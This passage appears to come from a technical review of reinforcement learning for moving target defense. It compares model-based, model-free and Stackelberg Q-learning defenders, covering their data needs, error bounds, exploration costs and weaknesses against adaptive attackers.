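Model-based learning usually needs less data because it can reuse its model of the system. In the web application, Q-learning keeps 5,616 separate estimates for each player, one for each combination of current configuration, next configuration and attack (4 × 4 × 351). But the harm from an attack depends only on the new configuration, and the migration cost depends only on the two configurations. A model-based learner could therefore measure 1,404 attack effects and 16 migration costs and calculate the rest. If a software patch then made one attack harmless, the learner could correct the affected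 entries and plan again, while Q-learning would need further trials to revise every value that depended on them.

However, a wrong model can lead to bad decisions everywhere at once. Bose and colleagues show that if the estimated reward per step is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward. At their discount factor of 0.9, this bound is $20\varepsilon$. Model-free learning avoids errors from false assumptions about how the system works, such as the assumption that attacks never stop. But if it trains in a simulator, it still depends on the simulator being realistic.

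Exploration is risky in both cases. Sengupta and Kambhampati's learner initially chooses at random 10% of the time. In Li and colleagues' table, a random move costs 7.25 on average and an update without a move costs 2, so this exploration would add about 0.5 per step for a defender who would otherwise stay put. On a live system, the larger danger is that a random move exposes a serious weakness. A planner with a rough model can rule out such moves before trying them. Bose and colleagues' learner doesn't explore deliberately. This avoids the direct cost, but the learner gets no new evidence about configurations it avoids, so the defender may never find out if the attackers who made a configuration dangerous have left.

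One compromise is to do most of the learning in simulation. Bose and colleagues describe a method by Li and Zheng that trains a policy against known attacks, assuming the attacker gains what the defender loses, and then lets it adjust briefly to real attacks. This limits the time spent experimenting on the live system, but the policy may adjust poorly to an attack unlike any in its training.

Any learner that treats past attacks as a fixed feature of the environment has trouble with an attacker who adapts. The bandit-based learner's cycle in the web application is one example, and a model-based defender can have the same problem. If its policy is deterministic, an attacker who works out the defender's estimates can predict the next configuration. Bose and colleagues' method did well against attackers who tried this, compared with other methods that do not plan for the attacker's response,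 but they did not compare it with a Stackelberg policy.

Stackelberg Q-learning accounts for the attacker's response in advance and can randomise, which protects the defender as long as the attacker's simulated rewards are right. If a real attacker has different goals, the learned policy may protect the wrong configuration, and the method does not correct it after training. A defender could combine the approaches by estimating the attacker's payoffs from real attacks and solving for a new commitment whenever the estimates change. It would then have to handle attackers who feign other payoffs, and when the attacker's best options are nearly tied, it would need a safety margin at least as large as the error in its estimates.
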